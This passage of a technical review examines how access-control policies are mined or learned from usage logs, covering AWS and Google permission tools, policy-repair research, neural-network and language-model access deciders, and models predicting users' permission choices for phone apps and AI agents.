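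One safeguard is to write some prohibitions before learning starts. In complain mode, AppArmor still enforces explicit "deny" rules in the profile, so a rule denying the web server access to `/var/backups` would have stopped the intruder. Android's policy likewise contains "neverallow" rules, which forbid certain permissions regardless of what a manufacturer finds in its logs. By default, AppArmor does not log accesses that a deny rule blocks, so an administrator who wants to know whether someone tried to read the backups has to turn that logging on.

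## Generating cloud permissions from usage records

Companies that rent computers and storage from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) can learn permissions much as AppArmor does in complain mode. They grant broad permissions, let people and programs work, and later cut the permissions back to what the log supports. AWS calls its permission system Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM role is an identity that has its own policies and that a person or program can take on for a task, so it is more like a user account than a role in RBAC.

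D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, give several reasons why cloud policies grant too much. Developers often start with broad permissions so they can concentrate on building the application. They may not know exactly what it needs or fully understand the policy language, and some rely on ready-made policies from the provider. One such policy allowed 80 actions, but the role that held it used at most 11. Narrowing a policy afterwards takes time and expertise, and doesn't make the application work any better.

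### What the log records and leaves out

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records activity in an account. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) reproduces an entry in which a user called Alice starts a virtual machine. The entry contains the time, the region of the data center, Alice's internet address and the program she used. It has no error code, which means the request succeeded. If Alice always starts machines in the same region, a miner can limit her permission to that region.

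Using some permissions leaves no record that a policy generator can use. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, CloudTrail does not track `PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service, and AWS's policy generator can't identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file. Someone could use either kind of permission every day, and a policy generated from the log would still omit it. AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM* warns administrators not to base permission decisions solely on missing tracking information.

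### Mining rules from 4.7 million actions

Sanders and Yue obtained 16 months of CloudTrail data from a software company, covering 4.7 million actions by 38 users. The company let its users do everything, so the log had no gaps like Ben's, which occur when the system blocks an action someone needs. Sanders and Yue left out automated programs, which behaved so consistently that simple methods could produce good policies for them.

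The data had 1,748 attributes, far more than the 20 or so that Rhapsody can handle. Sanders and Yue kept the 15 most common useful ones for most experiments and 40 for another. They also replaced internet addresses with a US state or a country, because users' addresses change often. Their algorithm then works in three steps:

1. It finds combinations of attribute values that appear in at least a set share of the log entries, usually 10%.
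2. It turns each combination into a candidate rule and gives it a score.
3. It adds the best rule to the policy, sets aside the entries that rule covers, and starts again with the rest until none remain.

The score weighs the log entries a rule covers against the unused access it would grant:

score = coverage + ω × (1 − over-privilege)

Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule matches. Over-privilege is the share of all valid combinations of attribute values that the rule would allow even though they don't appear in those entries. Suppose a broad rule has a coverage of 60% and an over-privilege of 10%, while a narrow one has 40% and 1%. The broad rule scores higher when ω is 1 (1.50 to 1.39), but the narrow rule scores higher when ω is 4 (4.36 to 4.20).

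In the reported experiments, however, a lower ω produced stricter policies, the opposite of what the formula implies. The program may have applied the weight to coverage instead.

The algorithm keeps adding rules until they cover the whole log, so the new policy permits any misuse in the log too.

### Testing the policy on a later period

To test a policy, Sanders and Yue mined it from one stretch of the log, the observation period, and scored it on the stretch immediately afterwards, the operation period. This imitates what would have happened if the company had put the policy into use. A random split of the log would be less realistic because, if an employee changed jobs in June, the training data would include some of their July actions and so already reflect the new job.

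Under-privilege is a wrong denial and over-privilege is a wrong grant, both judged by what users did in the operation period. The true positive rate is the share of later requests that the policy allows, and the false positive rate is the share of unused combinations that it allows. Like universal cross-validation, this test penalizes unused grants even if the company intended them.

Varying ω gives a range of policies, from strict to generous. Plotting their true positive rates against their false positive rates produces a curve, and the area under it would be 1 for a perfect miner.

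| Observation period | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

Longer observation periods generally raised both rates slightly, so the policies refused fewer requests but also granted more permissions that nobody used. Results from 7-day and 15-day periods fluctuated more, and Sanders and Yue chose 30 days to balance accuracy, stability and running time.

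They also tested a simple role-based method that grants the permissions people used during the observation period. Its only adjustable setting is the length of that period, which they varied from 3 to 120 days. The area under its curve was 0.927, compared with 0.997 for the attribute rules. With 30 days of data, the attribute miner could allow more of the later requests than the simple method could with 120.

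Changes in what users did over time help explain this. The average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 63 in the last, but users averaged 168 over all 16 months. A month's log therefore misses much of what people eventually do, and policies from a method that cannot generalize will keep denying new actions.

Even scores this high leave many errors. The average user took more than 9,000 actions a month, so a policy with a true positive rate of 99.9% would still refuse about nine of them. At one setting the false positive rate was 5%, which means the policy allowed about 25 million unused combinations out of 510 million valid ones. The low percentage makes the policy look tighter than it is, although many of those combinations differ only in a detail such as the user's location and so are not separate permissions.

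### Repairing a policy instead of generating one

Sanders and Yue's miner generates a policy from scratch. IAM-PolicyRefiner, a tool by D'Antoni and colleagues, most of them at AWS, instead repairs a policy that a person has already written. It keeps the policy's structure and narrows the values in it. The result must allow every request in the log and nothing that the original refused. The tool looks for the least permissive policy that meets these conditions.

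In their example, an instructor named Emma stores students' work on AWS for her teaching assistants to grade. She doesn't yet know the final folder names or the assistants' internet addresses, so she writes a broad policy and holds a practice run. The tool then narrows her policy using the log:

| Purpose | Emma's policy | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|
| List files | Any folder | Folders under `fall/` |
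| Read files | Any action starting with `Get`, on any file | `GetObject`, on files under `fall/` |
| Write files | Any action starting with `Put`, on any file | `PutObject`, on files under `fall/grade/` |
| Use encryption keys | Any action, with any key, from any address | Encrypt and decrypt, with one key, from addresses starting with 10.226 |

The tool matches each request to the policy statement that allowed it. For each statement, it then finds the narrowest value that covers all the matched requests. The log contains two uploads, `fall/grade/h1/luke.doc` and `fall/grade/t1/jane.doc`. Both paths begin with `fall/grade/`, so the new policy allows uploads anywhere under that folder.

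To give a single answer, the tool has to limit the patterns it can use. If two logged values are "aa" and "aaa", then "starts with aa" and "ends with aa" both fit, and neither is narrower than the other. Allowing only "starts with" patterns removes the ambiguity. Natarajan's learner similarly requires a set of policies that always has a single tightest one.

A generator working from the log alone could not have determined which details matter. It could have allowed access only to the exact files in the log, which would have prevented an assistant from opening a new student's homework, or only at the times of day in the log. Emma's policy shows which details matter because it specifies folders, actions and addresses but not times. However, repair can only remove permissions, so if Emma had forgotten one that her assistants need, the refined policy would lack it too.

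The refined policy also meets only one of Emma's two security goals. She wants to stop assistants from overwriting submissions and from reading those assigned to another group. They can no longer overwrite submissions, which are in a different folder from the graded work, but they can still read everything under `fall/`. And if Emma names the next term's folder `spring/`, the policy will lock assistants out of it.

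D'Antoni and colleagues assume that the log contains no malicious requests, because companies often run applications privately before opening them to users. The tool ignores how often a request occurs, so a single bad entry can loosen the policy. If one assistant had overwritten a submission during the practice run, the uploads would have had only `fall/` in common, and the refined policy would have let every assistant overwrite every submission.

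### What the repairs removed

D'Antoni et al. tested the tool on 11 real roles from four AWS accounts that their colleagues had volunteered, using three months of logs from 2023. On average, the tool removed 76% of the actions the roles could perform. One role went from 76 statements and 726 actions to 12 statements and 20 actions.

They tested whether the new policies were too narrow by refining each one using only the first part of its log. When refined on the first 5% of requests, six of the 11 policies allowed everything in the rest of the log. One of the others, refined on the first 10%, allowed only 62% of requests. The early entries for roles like this one came from setting up resources that the application later deleted or replaced. When refined on half the log, all 11 policies allowed every request.

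This is good evidence that the repaired policies can handle ordinary work for the next month or two. A three-month log can't show whether they would block something that happens once a year. The test also measures only wrong denials, so it doesn't show whether the account owners intended the remaining permissions.

A second version of the tool takes a list of actions a role has not used and adds a statement denying them. At first it denied everything for all six test roles. The unused actions came from different AWS services, so their names had no common beginning, and the only pattern that covered them all was the one that matches any name. After D’Antoni and colleagues let the tool list separate names, it cut the number of allowed actions by an average of 57%.

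### The providers' own tools

AWS and Google both offer tools that compare permissions with recent use:

| Tool | Period it examines | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| AWS policy generation | Up to 90 days | A new policy based on the actions used |
| AWS unused access analyzer | 1–365 days | Deleting unused roles and keys; narrower versions of existing policies |
| AWS Security Hub | 90 days, fixed | Narrower versions of existing policies |
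| Google Cloud role recommendations | Up to 90 days | Removing a role or replacing it with a smaller one |

AWS offers tools for both generating policies and repairing existing ones. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation now extends coverage* (2023) describes generated policies as a starting point and announces support for more than 200 services. The generator leaves blanks for resource names, which the administrator should fill in. It also reviews actions that the system refused, so the draft could permit an action that had been blocked, as can happen with audit2allow. AWS (2024) added recommendations for repairing an existing policy, and AWS (2026) brought similar ones to Security Hub, its central security service.

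Google's tool follows past use less strictly. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a machine-learning model that predicts which unused permissions someone is likely to need. If many users who need permissions A and B also use C, the model may suggest keeping C for a user who has used only A and B. It also uses the permission groupings in Google's ready-made roles and similarities between permission names. Attribute rules fill gaps in a log in a similar way, but Google's model also uses patterns from other Google Cloud customers.

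Google Cloud also counts a permission as used when a program only checks whether it has that permission. A program that routinely checks a hundred permissions would make all of them look necessary.

The tool makes no recommendations for some roles, such as those that apply only under certain conditions. By default, Google waits for 90 days of data before recommending a change. Administrators can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for roles in a single project, but Google warns that this might make the recommendations less accurate.

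None of these tools changes a policy by itself. An AWS administrator reviews the draft, edits it and attaches it to a role, and a Google administrator applies or dismisses each recommendation. The reviewer can keep a permission with no logged use, but only if they know why someone might need it.

### A recovery job that runs once a year

Suppose a company tests its backups every year on January 15, using a recovery role that reads the backup files, decrypts them and creates a new database. A tool with a 90-day window will list the permissions for these actions as unused from mid-April until the following January. An administrator who checks on a random day has about a 75% chance of seeing them on the list.

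If the administrator removes the permissions in May and the database keeps working, the company discovers the mistake when the next test fails in January, with little harm done. But if the database breaks down in August, the company discovers it during an emergency, when the person who can restore the permissions may be asleep or on holiday.

A longer window helps with the test, but the maximum given in AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* is 365 days, which is barely enough. If the company holds the next test on January 20, the permissions will look unused for the five days before it. AWS also keeps a simpler record of when someone last tried to use a service, which normally goes back at least 400 days, according to AWS's *GenerateServiceLastAccessedDetails*.

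Real emergencies don't follow a calendar. If they occur at random, once every T days on average, the probability that a window of W days contains none is:

P(no use) = e^(−W/T)

If an emergency happens once a year on average, a 90-day window of usage records will miss it 78% of the time, and a 365-day window will miss it 37% of the time. If it happens once every five years on average, even a 400-day window will miss it 80% of the time.

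Google's model might keep the permissions if other customers use them alongside ones the recovery role uses more often. But to protect customers' privacy, Google drops rare patterns of use before training the model, and these probably include disaster recovery.

The company could deal with the problem more directly by running the test every two months, so that the log always contains a recent one. It could also label the recovery role and set AWS's unused access analyzer to skip roles with that label. This works because someone at the company knows what the role is for.

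Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* claims that most security teams know roughly how large their unused-permission problem is but can't fix it without breaking something. Sonrai is a security vendor with an interest in the problem, so its claim is weak evidence of how common this is. But the recovery role shows why a careful team might hesitate to remove unused permissions.

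### What happens when the tightening repeats

Sanders and Yue present policy mining as a continuous process in which the company regularly mines a new policy from the latest log. Similarly, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, Security Hub checks its findings every 24 hours, and if an administrator removes only some of the unused permissions, it opens a new finding for the rest.

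A policy can only shrink under repeated repair, because each new version contains only permissions from the previous one. Once an administrator has removed a permission, it can't appear in the log as successfully used. A permission stays in the policy only if it is used in every window.

Suppose a role has a 90% chance of using a certain permission in any 90-day period, independently of other periods. If an administrator reviews the role every 90 days and removes permissions unused since the last review, this permission's chance of surviving four reviews is 0.9⁴, or 66%. After eight reviews, about two years, it is 43%. A single review covering the first 360 days would remove the permission only if it went unused in all four periods, so its chance of survival would be 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%.

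An administrator who checks older logs could find that a removed permission was once useful. AWS's list of recently used services won't show this, because it covers only the services that the current policy allows. An older post on AWS's security blog gives the example of a policy that once allowed every service and now allows only file storage. The list then shows only file storage, even if the user used other services before.

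Refused requests provide newer evidence. If the recovery role tries to read a backup after losing its permission, CloudTrail can record the failed attempt. A tool could treat that entry as a sign that the role needs the permission back. But an intruder's blocked attempt would leave the same entry, so restoring permissions automatically would carry the same risk as audit2allow.

Security Hub automatically closes a finding about an unused permission when the role starts using that permission, even if an intruder is the one using it. If an intruder takes over the recovery role in June and copies the backups, the warning about its unused permissions will disappear, and the role will look as if it needs those permissions for the next 90 days.

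## Neural networks and ensembles that decide access directly

Google's role recommendations use machine learning to suggest changes to a policy that people can still read. A learned decision model instead decides each access request directly, without a written policy. It may match an organization's past decisions more closely than rules do, but an administrator who disagrees with a decision has no rule to correct.

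### Amazon's contest

In 2013 Amazon ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Entrants had to predict whether the company would approve an employee's request for access to a resource. OpenML's *Amazon_employee_access* (2015), a public copy of the data, explains the motive. Employees often learn what access they need only when a system blocks them, and a supervisor then has to grant it manually. A model that learned from past decisions could save much of this work when people join the company or change roles.

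Each record contains the resource's ID number and eight facts about the employee, such as their manager, department and job title. The label is 1 if a supervisor approved access and 0 if they refused it. Because the label records a human decision, it is closer to the intended policy than a log entry that shows only what a system allowed. But supervisors make mistakes, and a model trained on their decisions learns those mistakes too.

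Of the 32,769 requests in the data, supervisors approved 30,872 and refused 1,897. A program that approves everything is therefore right 94.2% of the time. Its F1 score is even higher, at 0.97, because it never denies a request the supervisors approved. But it also approves every request they refused, so its false positive rate is 100%.

The contest instead used the area under the curve (AUC), as Sanders and Yue did for cloud policies. It equals the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen approved request a higher score than a randomly chosen refused one. Approving everything gives all requests the same score, which makes the AUC 0.5, no better than guessing. OpenML lists results for several simple methods:

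| Method | Error rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with a single question | 6% | 0.52 |
| Naive Bayes, which treats each attribute as separate evidence | 11% | 0.77 |
| Nearest neighbor, which relies on the most similar past request | 6% | 0.81 |

Naive Bayes makes almost twice as many errors as the single-question tree but is far better at telling approvals from refusals.

Even with a high AUC, the company still has to choose a cutoff. If a model's cutoff caught 60% of the requests that supervisors refused but also refused 5% of those they approved, the model would correctly refuse 1,138 requests in the contest data and wrongly refuse 1,544. Its accuracy would be 93.0%, lower than that of approving everything. Whether the model would still be better than approving everything depends on how much worse a wrong grant is than a wrong denial, which the AUC doesn't take into account.

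### The winning mixture

Duan and Solecki published the code for their winning entry as *amazonaccess*. Duan's part combines 14 models: five logistic regressions, five random forests and four gradient-boosting models. A logistic regression adds up weighted evidence, a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Solecki's part adds more models of the same general kinds, including two forests of 1,999 trees each. The final score is a weighted average, two-thirds Duan's and one-third Solecki's.

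Much of the work went into preparing the inputs. Solecki's code combines attributes in pairs and triples, so that a model can learn about a particular job title under a particular manager. It also calculates what share of a department's requests are for a given resource. These calculations include the requests in the contest's test set, though not their answers. A company that has to answer each request as it arrives could not do this, because it would not yet have the later requests.

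Cotrini Jimenez counts 15 models in the winning mixture and argues that the winners' methods are unsuitable for mining ABAC policies. The contest rewarded accurate prediction and didn't penalize long or unreadable models. Like ordinary cross-validation, it also scored only requests that employees had made, so the results don't show how the winning entry would classify an unusual request from an intruder.

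### Replacing the policy with a neural network

In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022), Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues proposed letting a neural network make access decisions. They knew of no earlier access-control system based on deep learning.

The system built by Nobi and colleagues uses whatever an organization has already recorded about its users and resources. A shop's administrator who writes ABAC rules might first define a "platinum" customer using join date, spending and credit history. The network can use those three records directly, so the administrator doesn't have to design the attribute. But when people design an attribute, they also have to decide which facts should affect access. Nobi and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pick up human biases from raw records.

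The program turns each record into a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each fact and a 1 marking its value. The network then outputs a probability p for each operation, such as reading or editing, and the system grants the operation if p is above 0.5. During training, the network adjusts its internal weights to reduce the following quantity:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a grant in the data and 0 for a denial. For a grant, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. This formula weights wrong grants and wrong denials equally, but a designer can give one kind more weight or move the cutoff.

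Nobi and colleagues tested three network designs on two Amazon datasets and eight artificial ones, which they generated from known rules with up to 6,000 users and four operations. In six of the artificial datasets, they hid some of the facts that the rules used, because real records rarely contain everything that matters to a decision. They trained each method on 80% of the entries and tested it on the rest.

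| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Stoller | 0 to 0.25 | among the lowest |
| Rhapsody | 0.20 to 0.85 | among the lowest |
| Random forest | below 0.90 on average | 0.06 to 0.23 on artificial data |
| Neural networks | above 0.95 on balanced data | below 0.05 on most datasets |

The networks clearly did best on the artificial data. On the larger artificial datasets, their F1 was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than a random forest's. Much of their advantage over rule miners therefore came from using machine learning at all, rather than a deep network.

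The comparison also puts Xu and Stoller's approach at a disadvantage. Nobi and colleagues used Xu and Stoller's algorithm for permission tables, which avoids granting anything missing from the table, so it was likely to do badly on hidden entries. Xu and Stoller's version for logs might have done better.

The networks had no clear advantage on the Amazon data. All the machine-learning methods had high F1 scores on the contest data, but approving every request also gives a high score, and the networks wrongly granted a large share of the requests that had been refused. In the other Amazon dataset, some users with identical attributes had different permissions. Neither networks nor attribute rules can reproduce such differences, because both give the same answer for identical inputs. Nobi and colleagues respond that the Amazon data covers only a small part of the company and doesn't reflect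 how complex its permissions are.

Even the good results on artificial data leave most possible requests untested. One dataset has 4,500 users and 4,500 resources, but only 10,964 of the more than 20 million possible pairs appear in the data. If the rules forbid nearly all the others, and the network wrongly grants the first operation on 5% of them, it would make about a million wrong grants, compared with 6,383 rightful ones in the data. The network's real error rate on those pairs could be much lower or higher than 5%, since the test included none of them.

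### What an administrator can do with a written rule

Karimi and colleagues want mined rules to be concise because administrators have to interpret, audit and manage them. In the office example, two rules cover every access decision. The owner can see from them that nobody in sales may edit the ledger, including anyone hired later, as long as their personnel record is correct.

For larger policies, a program can do this check. Cotrini Jimenez describes policy analysis, in which an administrator writes a requirement in a formal language and software uses logic to determine whether the policy meets it. Such software has found contradictions and unnecessary permissions in existing policies.

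A company can partly audit a neural network too, by running it on all 20 million pairs of current users and resources and looking for unacceptable grants. But this doesn't cover a future employee with a new combination of attributes. A network that takes 16 facts as input, each with only six possible values, has 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, possible inputs.

*Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that earlier researchers doubted whether neural networks were suitable for access control, because people can't interpret the networks' decisions. Nobi and colleagues respond to this objection with two methods for explaining those decisions.

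### Which facts mattered, and how they combined

Integrated Gradients, the first method, gives each input a score for its influence on a decision. It starts from a neutral input, changes it gradually into the real one, and adds up how much each fact moves the output along the way:

score of fact i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output, x is the real input, x′ is the neutral one, and α runs from 0 to 1.

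Nobi and colleagues used it to explain why their network let the user Dave use the resource projectD. The method identified one fact about Dave and one about the resource as most important. Such explanations help with debugging, for example by showing that the network relies heavily on something that should be irrelevant.

However, the scores don't reveal the rule. Suppose one network grants access to people who work in accounts and are managers, while another grants it to people who work in accounts or are managers. Let a be 1 for people who work in accounts and b be 1 for managers, and let each be 0 otherwise. The first network computes ab and the second computes a + b − ab. For a manager in accounts, with a neutral input of 0 for both a and b, Integrated Gradients gives each fact a score of 0.5 in both networks. An auditor who saw only these scores could not tell whether an accounts clerk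 would also get access. Nobi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't show how facts combine.

Their second method therefore trains a decision tree to imitate the network, using the network's probabilities instead of the original grants and refusals. With a limit of eight questions per decision, the tree gave a readable rule for Dave's access. One condition was that a certain fact about him had a value between 31 and 63. But these numbers are codes for categories, such as departments, so the condition may group categories that have nothing in common.

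The tree also only approximates the network. If it agreed with the network on 97% of 20 million pairs, it would be wrong about the network's decision on the other 600,000. A company could avoid this by enforcing the tree itself, but it would then be using an explicit policy again and would lose whatever accuracy the network had added.

### Changing one decision

If the owner of the office no longer wants accounts staff to read the client list, the administrator can delete the rule that allows it. Deleting the rule changes every decision that depended only on it, and no others.

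A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that many decisions share. Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Nobi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, which means training the existing network further on examples of the new decision. They warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. After removing Ana's access to the client list, the administrator would have to check that she can still edit the ledger, and in a large company would have to check millions of such decisions.

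Later work has looked for easier ways to manage these models. *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning* (Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2023) uses unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch. This could help if some of the grants a company trained on turn out to be misuse, though someone first has to identify them. Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in a review with the same title as the 2022 survey, still describe machine learning in access control as in its infancy.

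A simpler solution is to put written rules in front of the network. Nobi and colleagues suggest running the network alongside RBAC, with RBAC's decision taking precedence when the two disagree, or in the background as a monitor, rather than immediately replacing existing access control. A written prohibition then takes effect at once and is easy to check. But if administrators correct every bad decision this way, written exceptions will accumulate, as they do when administrators add exceptions by name to correct an explicit policy.

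### Getting access by changing attributes

Someone who can change the records a system relies on may be able to gain access. Even with an explicit rule that lets accounts staff read the ledger, a salesperson whose personnel record lists them in accounts can read it too, but the company can see from the rule which field to protect. With a neural network, small changes to several fields that look unimportant might be enough to gain access.

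Nobi and colleagues tested how changing a few facts could alter the network's decisions. They took 4,581 cases in which the network refused an operation and replaced the facts one at a time with those from a case it had granted, starting with the most influential. Changing one fact turned about 5% of the refusals into grants, and changing two turned about a third. Further changes raised the share to more than half, but after the sixth it fell below 40%. Some of the altered cases may have satisfied the original rules, so the new grants weren't necessarily errors. Nobi and colleagues present the technique as a way for administrators to estimate the effect of a change, but an attacker who could edit records might use the same information.

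Nobi and colleagues suggest training the network on altered examples so that it learns to resist them. Attackers can't usually change every field, and the researchers also point out that some records are more trustworthy than others, which could help in designing defenses. An employee can't easily alter the date they joined the company, for instance. But the records the researchers propose using also include logs of past accesses and the times people work, which employees control through their own behavior. A salesperson who opened harmless accounting documents every day might gradually look more like an accountant.

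Missing records could also cause trouble. An attribute rule would refuse the user, but a neural network still has to produce a probability. Nobi and colleagues leave open how well the network would handle deleted facts.

### Language models as access deciders

More recent systems use large language models, which can read a policy written in ordinary language. Most apply a policy that someone has written instead of inferring one from past decisions. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) also considers decisions tailored to an individual user, which require predicting that person's preferences.

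*Say What You Mean* (2025) describes LACE, a system for connected household and industrial devices. For each request, LACE searches a library of policies for one that applies and gives it to a language model, which decides whether to allow access. The best search methods found the right policy 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, the model has to use the wrong policy, and would decide correctly only by luck or by detecting the mismatch. DeepSeek-v3 made the best decisions of the models tested, while the large Llama 3.3 model was comparatively inaccurate and slow.

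*LLMAC* (2026) reports better results for a single language model that handles role-based rules, attribute-based rules and permissions set by a resource's owner. The model's accuracy was 98.5%, its precision 99.1% and its recall (true positive rate) 94.8%. Traditional access-control models did noticeably worse on the same test, which *LLMAC* attributes to their difficulty with decisions that depend on context.

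Some of that context would be easy to handle without a language model. One test case depends on whether a student has already submitted their homework. If the system records submissions, an ordinary ABAC rule can check this correctly every time, whereas a model with 98.5% accuracy would make about 1,500 mistakes in 100,000 similar requests. A language model is more useful where the policy is hard to turn into precise conditions, but in those cases the right answer is also harder to establish.

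The model also writes a reason for each decision, which could help an auditor. One refusal in the homework example reads "Homework already submitted or user not the author," which gives two possible reasons without identifying which one applied. An auditor would need to check even a more specific reason against the policy and the student's record, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong decision.

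### Turning audit logs into readable policies

Language models can also help people read an explicit policy while ordinary software continues to make the decisions. Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026), in *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs*, developed a tool for this called LANTERN. It works in two stages:

1. A language model looks at samples of the organization's files and writes a program that can read them. An improved version of Xu and Stoller's miner then finds the rules.
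2. Another prompt asks a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe those rules in plain English for managers.

Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the log directly to a language model and asking it for the rules. The table compares this with their two-stage method:

| Log entries | Language model alone | With the rule miner |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 13 rules in 195 seconds | 5 rules in 1.7 seconds |
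| 2,000 | 21 rules in 421 seconds | 10 rules in 17.9 seconds |
| 5,000 | no rules after 631 seconds | 3 rules in 19.7 seconds |
| 10,000 | no rules | 2 rules in 11.9 seconds |

When the log exceeded about 500 entries, the language model's rules covered much less of it. Removing repeated entries helped only up to about 700 entries. Newer models may handle longer logs, but a conventional miner is still likely to need less compute, and it gives the same result each time.

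With enough data, LANTERN's rules covered all the logged permissions in the main artificial dataset. On logs from an artificial organization that had set permissions separately for each file, coverage leveled off at 80–89%. Kumar and colleagues say the remaining permissions followed no pattern. On five larger benchmark logs, the rules covered 97–100% of the permissions.

Coverage doesn't measure how often the rules grant access wrongly, though. Kumar and colleagues interpret a falling number of rules as a sign of a more concise policy, but two rules for a log of 10,000 entries could also mean that the rules grant too much access. They also used clean artificial logs and warn that noisy or incomplete ones may give worse results.

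A different language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the plain-English descriptions against the original rules. Average accuracy ranged from 90.0% for a policy with three rules to 99.8% for one with 22. The shortest policy scored lowest because its description merged two overlapping rules. A manager who approved that description would have approved a policy slightly different from the one in force.

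A readable description could expose errors that statistical filters miss, such as the 15 clerks' shared right to approve payments. A finance manager who reads "clerks may approve payments" can object immediately, but only if the summary states the rule that plainly. LANTERN's prompt specifies an authoritative tone and a conclusion about how the policy protects the organization's assets, which could make a faulty policy sound sensible. Comparing the text with the rules can't show whether managers would notice such a fault, so researchers would have to plant a wrong grant in a policy and ask managers to review the description.

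## Predicting a user's permission decisions for phone apps and AI agents

A company-wide decision model learns from permissions granted to thousands of employees. For a phone or a personal AI agent, the intended policy is whatever the user wants, and the record consists of their answers to permission requests. These include many refusals, which most access logs lack. But each answer depends on what the user was doing at the time and how carefully they read the request. Someone may let a map app read their location on the way to a meeting but object if it does so overnight.

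### Phone apps

Android 6 asked users for permission the first time an app wanted a certain kind of data, then applied that answer to all the app's later requests for it. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, measured how often the first answer was still right for later requests. They put a modified version of Android on the phones of 131 people for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed something an app had just done, such as reading text messages, but the answer had no effect on the app. Participants wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests they were asked about.

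For the median user, repeating the first answer was wrong 15.4% of the time. A model that also used whether the app was visible on screen and how often the user had refused similar requests reduced this to 7.8%. The best version started with other people's answers, added 12 first-time answers from the new user, and was wrong 3.2% of the time.

Some users were much easier to predict than others, which the medians don't show. About half the participants allowed or refused almost everything, so their answers were easy to predict. For the other half, the first answer was wrong about 36% of the time. The best version reduced that error rate by 43%, to about 20%.

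### Asking people to train an imaginary assistant

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks using tools such as email or a booking site. To book a flight, it may need the user's name, date of birth, passport and credit card, and what it needs is often clear only once the task is under way. Asking the user to approve every item would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, so Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict which requests a user would approve.

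In an online study, 205 people in the US were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with particular tools. For each item of data, they could choose "always share", "share, but ask next time", "don't share, but ask next time" or "never share". In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of finance requests. They often trusted the assistant too much. When they wrongly believed the task required a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

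The assistant's mistakes also affected participants' willingness to grant permissions. When it asked for unnecessary data, the proportion of participants who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, and the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent's performance influences how much people let it do. However, participants may have refused the unnecessary items without losing trust in the assistant. Only five questions contained mistakes, so participants also had fewer chances to choose "always share", though that can't explain the rise in "never share".

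### How the model predicts an answer

The model combines two methods. In the first, OpenAI's o3-mini language model reads a description of the user, including their age group, education and attitude to privacy. It also reads the user's earlier decisions, along with the task, tool and data involved in each. It predicts whether the user will allow a new request and gives a confidence score.

The second method is collaborative filtering, which websites use to recommend films that people with similar tastes have liked. It represents each user and each request as a list of numbers, and adjusts these lists using the decisions that connect users to requests. To predict a decision, it multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results:

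score = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + u₃r₃ + …

Here u stands for the user's numbers and r for the request's, and a high score predicts approval. This method can't handle a request that nobody in the data has answered, but the language model can. The combined model therefore gives the language model collaborative filtering's most confident predictions as extra examples. Adding the less confident ones made the results worse.

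For training and testing, Wu and colleagues kept only the "always share" and "never share" answers, and left out participants who gave fewer than five such answers. This left 5,244 grants and 2,319 refusals from 181 people. They tested the model on questions that were not in the training data.

| Method | Accuracy | Unwanted requests granted | Wanted requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
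| Language model | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Both combined | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Granting every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. For a user with no earlier decisions, the combined model was right only 66.9% of the time, although it refused about 69% of unwanted requests. With earlier decisions from one to four questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

### What the error rate means over 1,000 requests

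Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in the same proportions as the study's data, so that the user wants to allow 693 and refuse 307. The combined model would make about 150 mistakes:

- Wrong grants: 307 × 0.152 ≈ 47
- Wrong denials: 693 × 0.148 ≈ 103

The wrong denials would interfere with the user's tasks, but the user could fix them by granting access later. Wijesekera and colleagues consider wrong grants worse because nobody can take back data once an app has it. The number of wrong grants also depends on what the agent asks for. If deceptive tools raised the share of unwanted requests to half, the same error rates would produce 76 wrong grants.

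The model could instead avoid most of its mistakes by deciding only when it is confident and leaving the rest to the user. At a strict confidence threshold, it decided 25.9% of requests with 94.4% accuracy. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and ask the user about the other 741.

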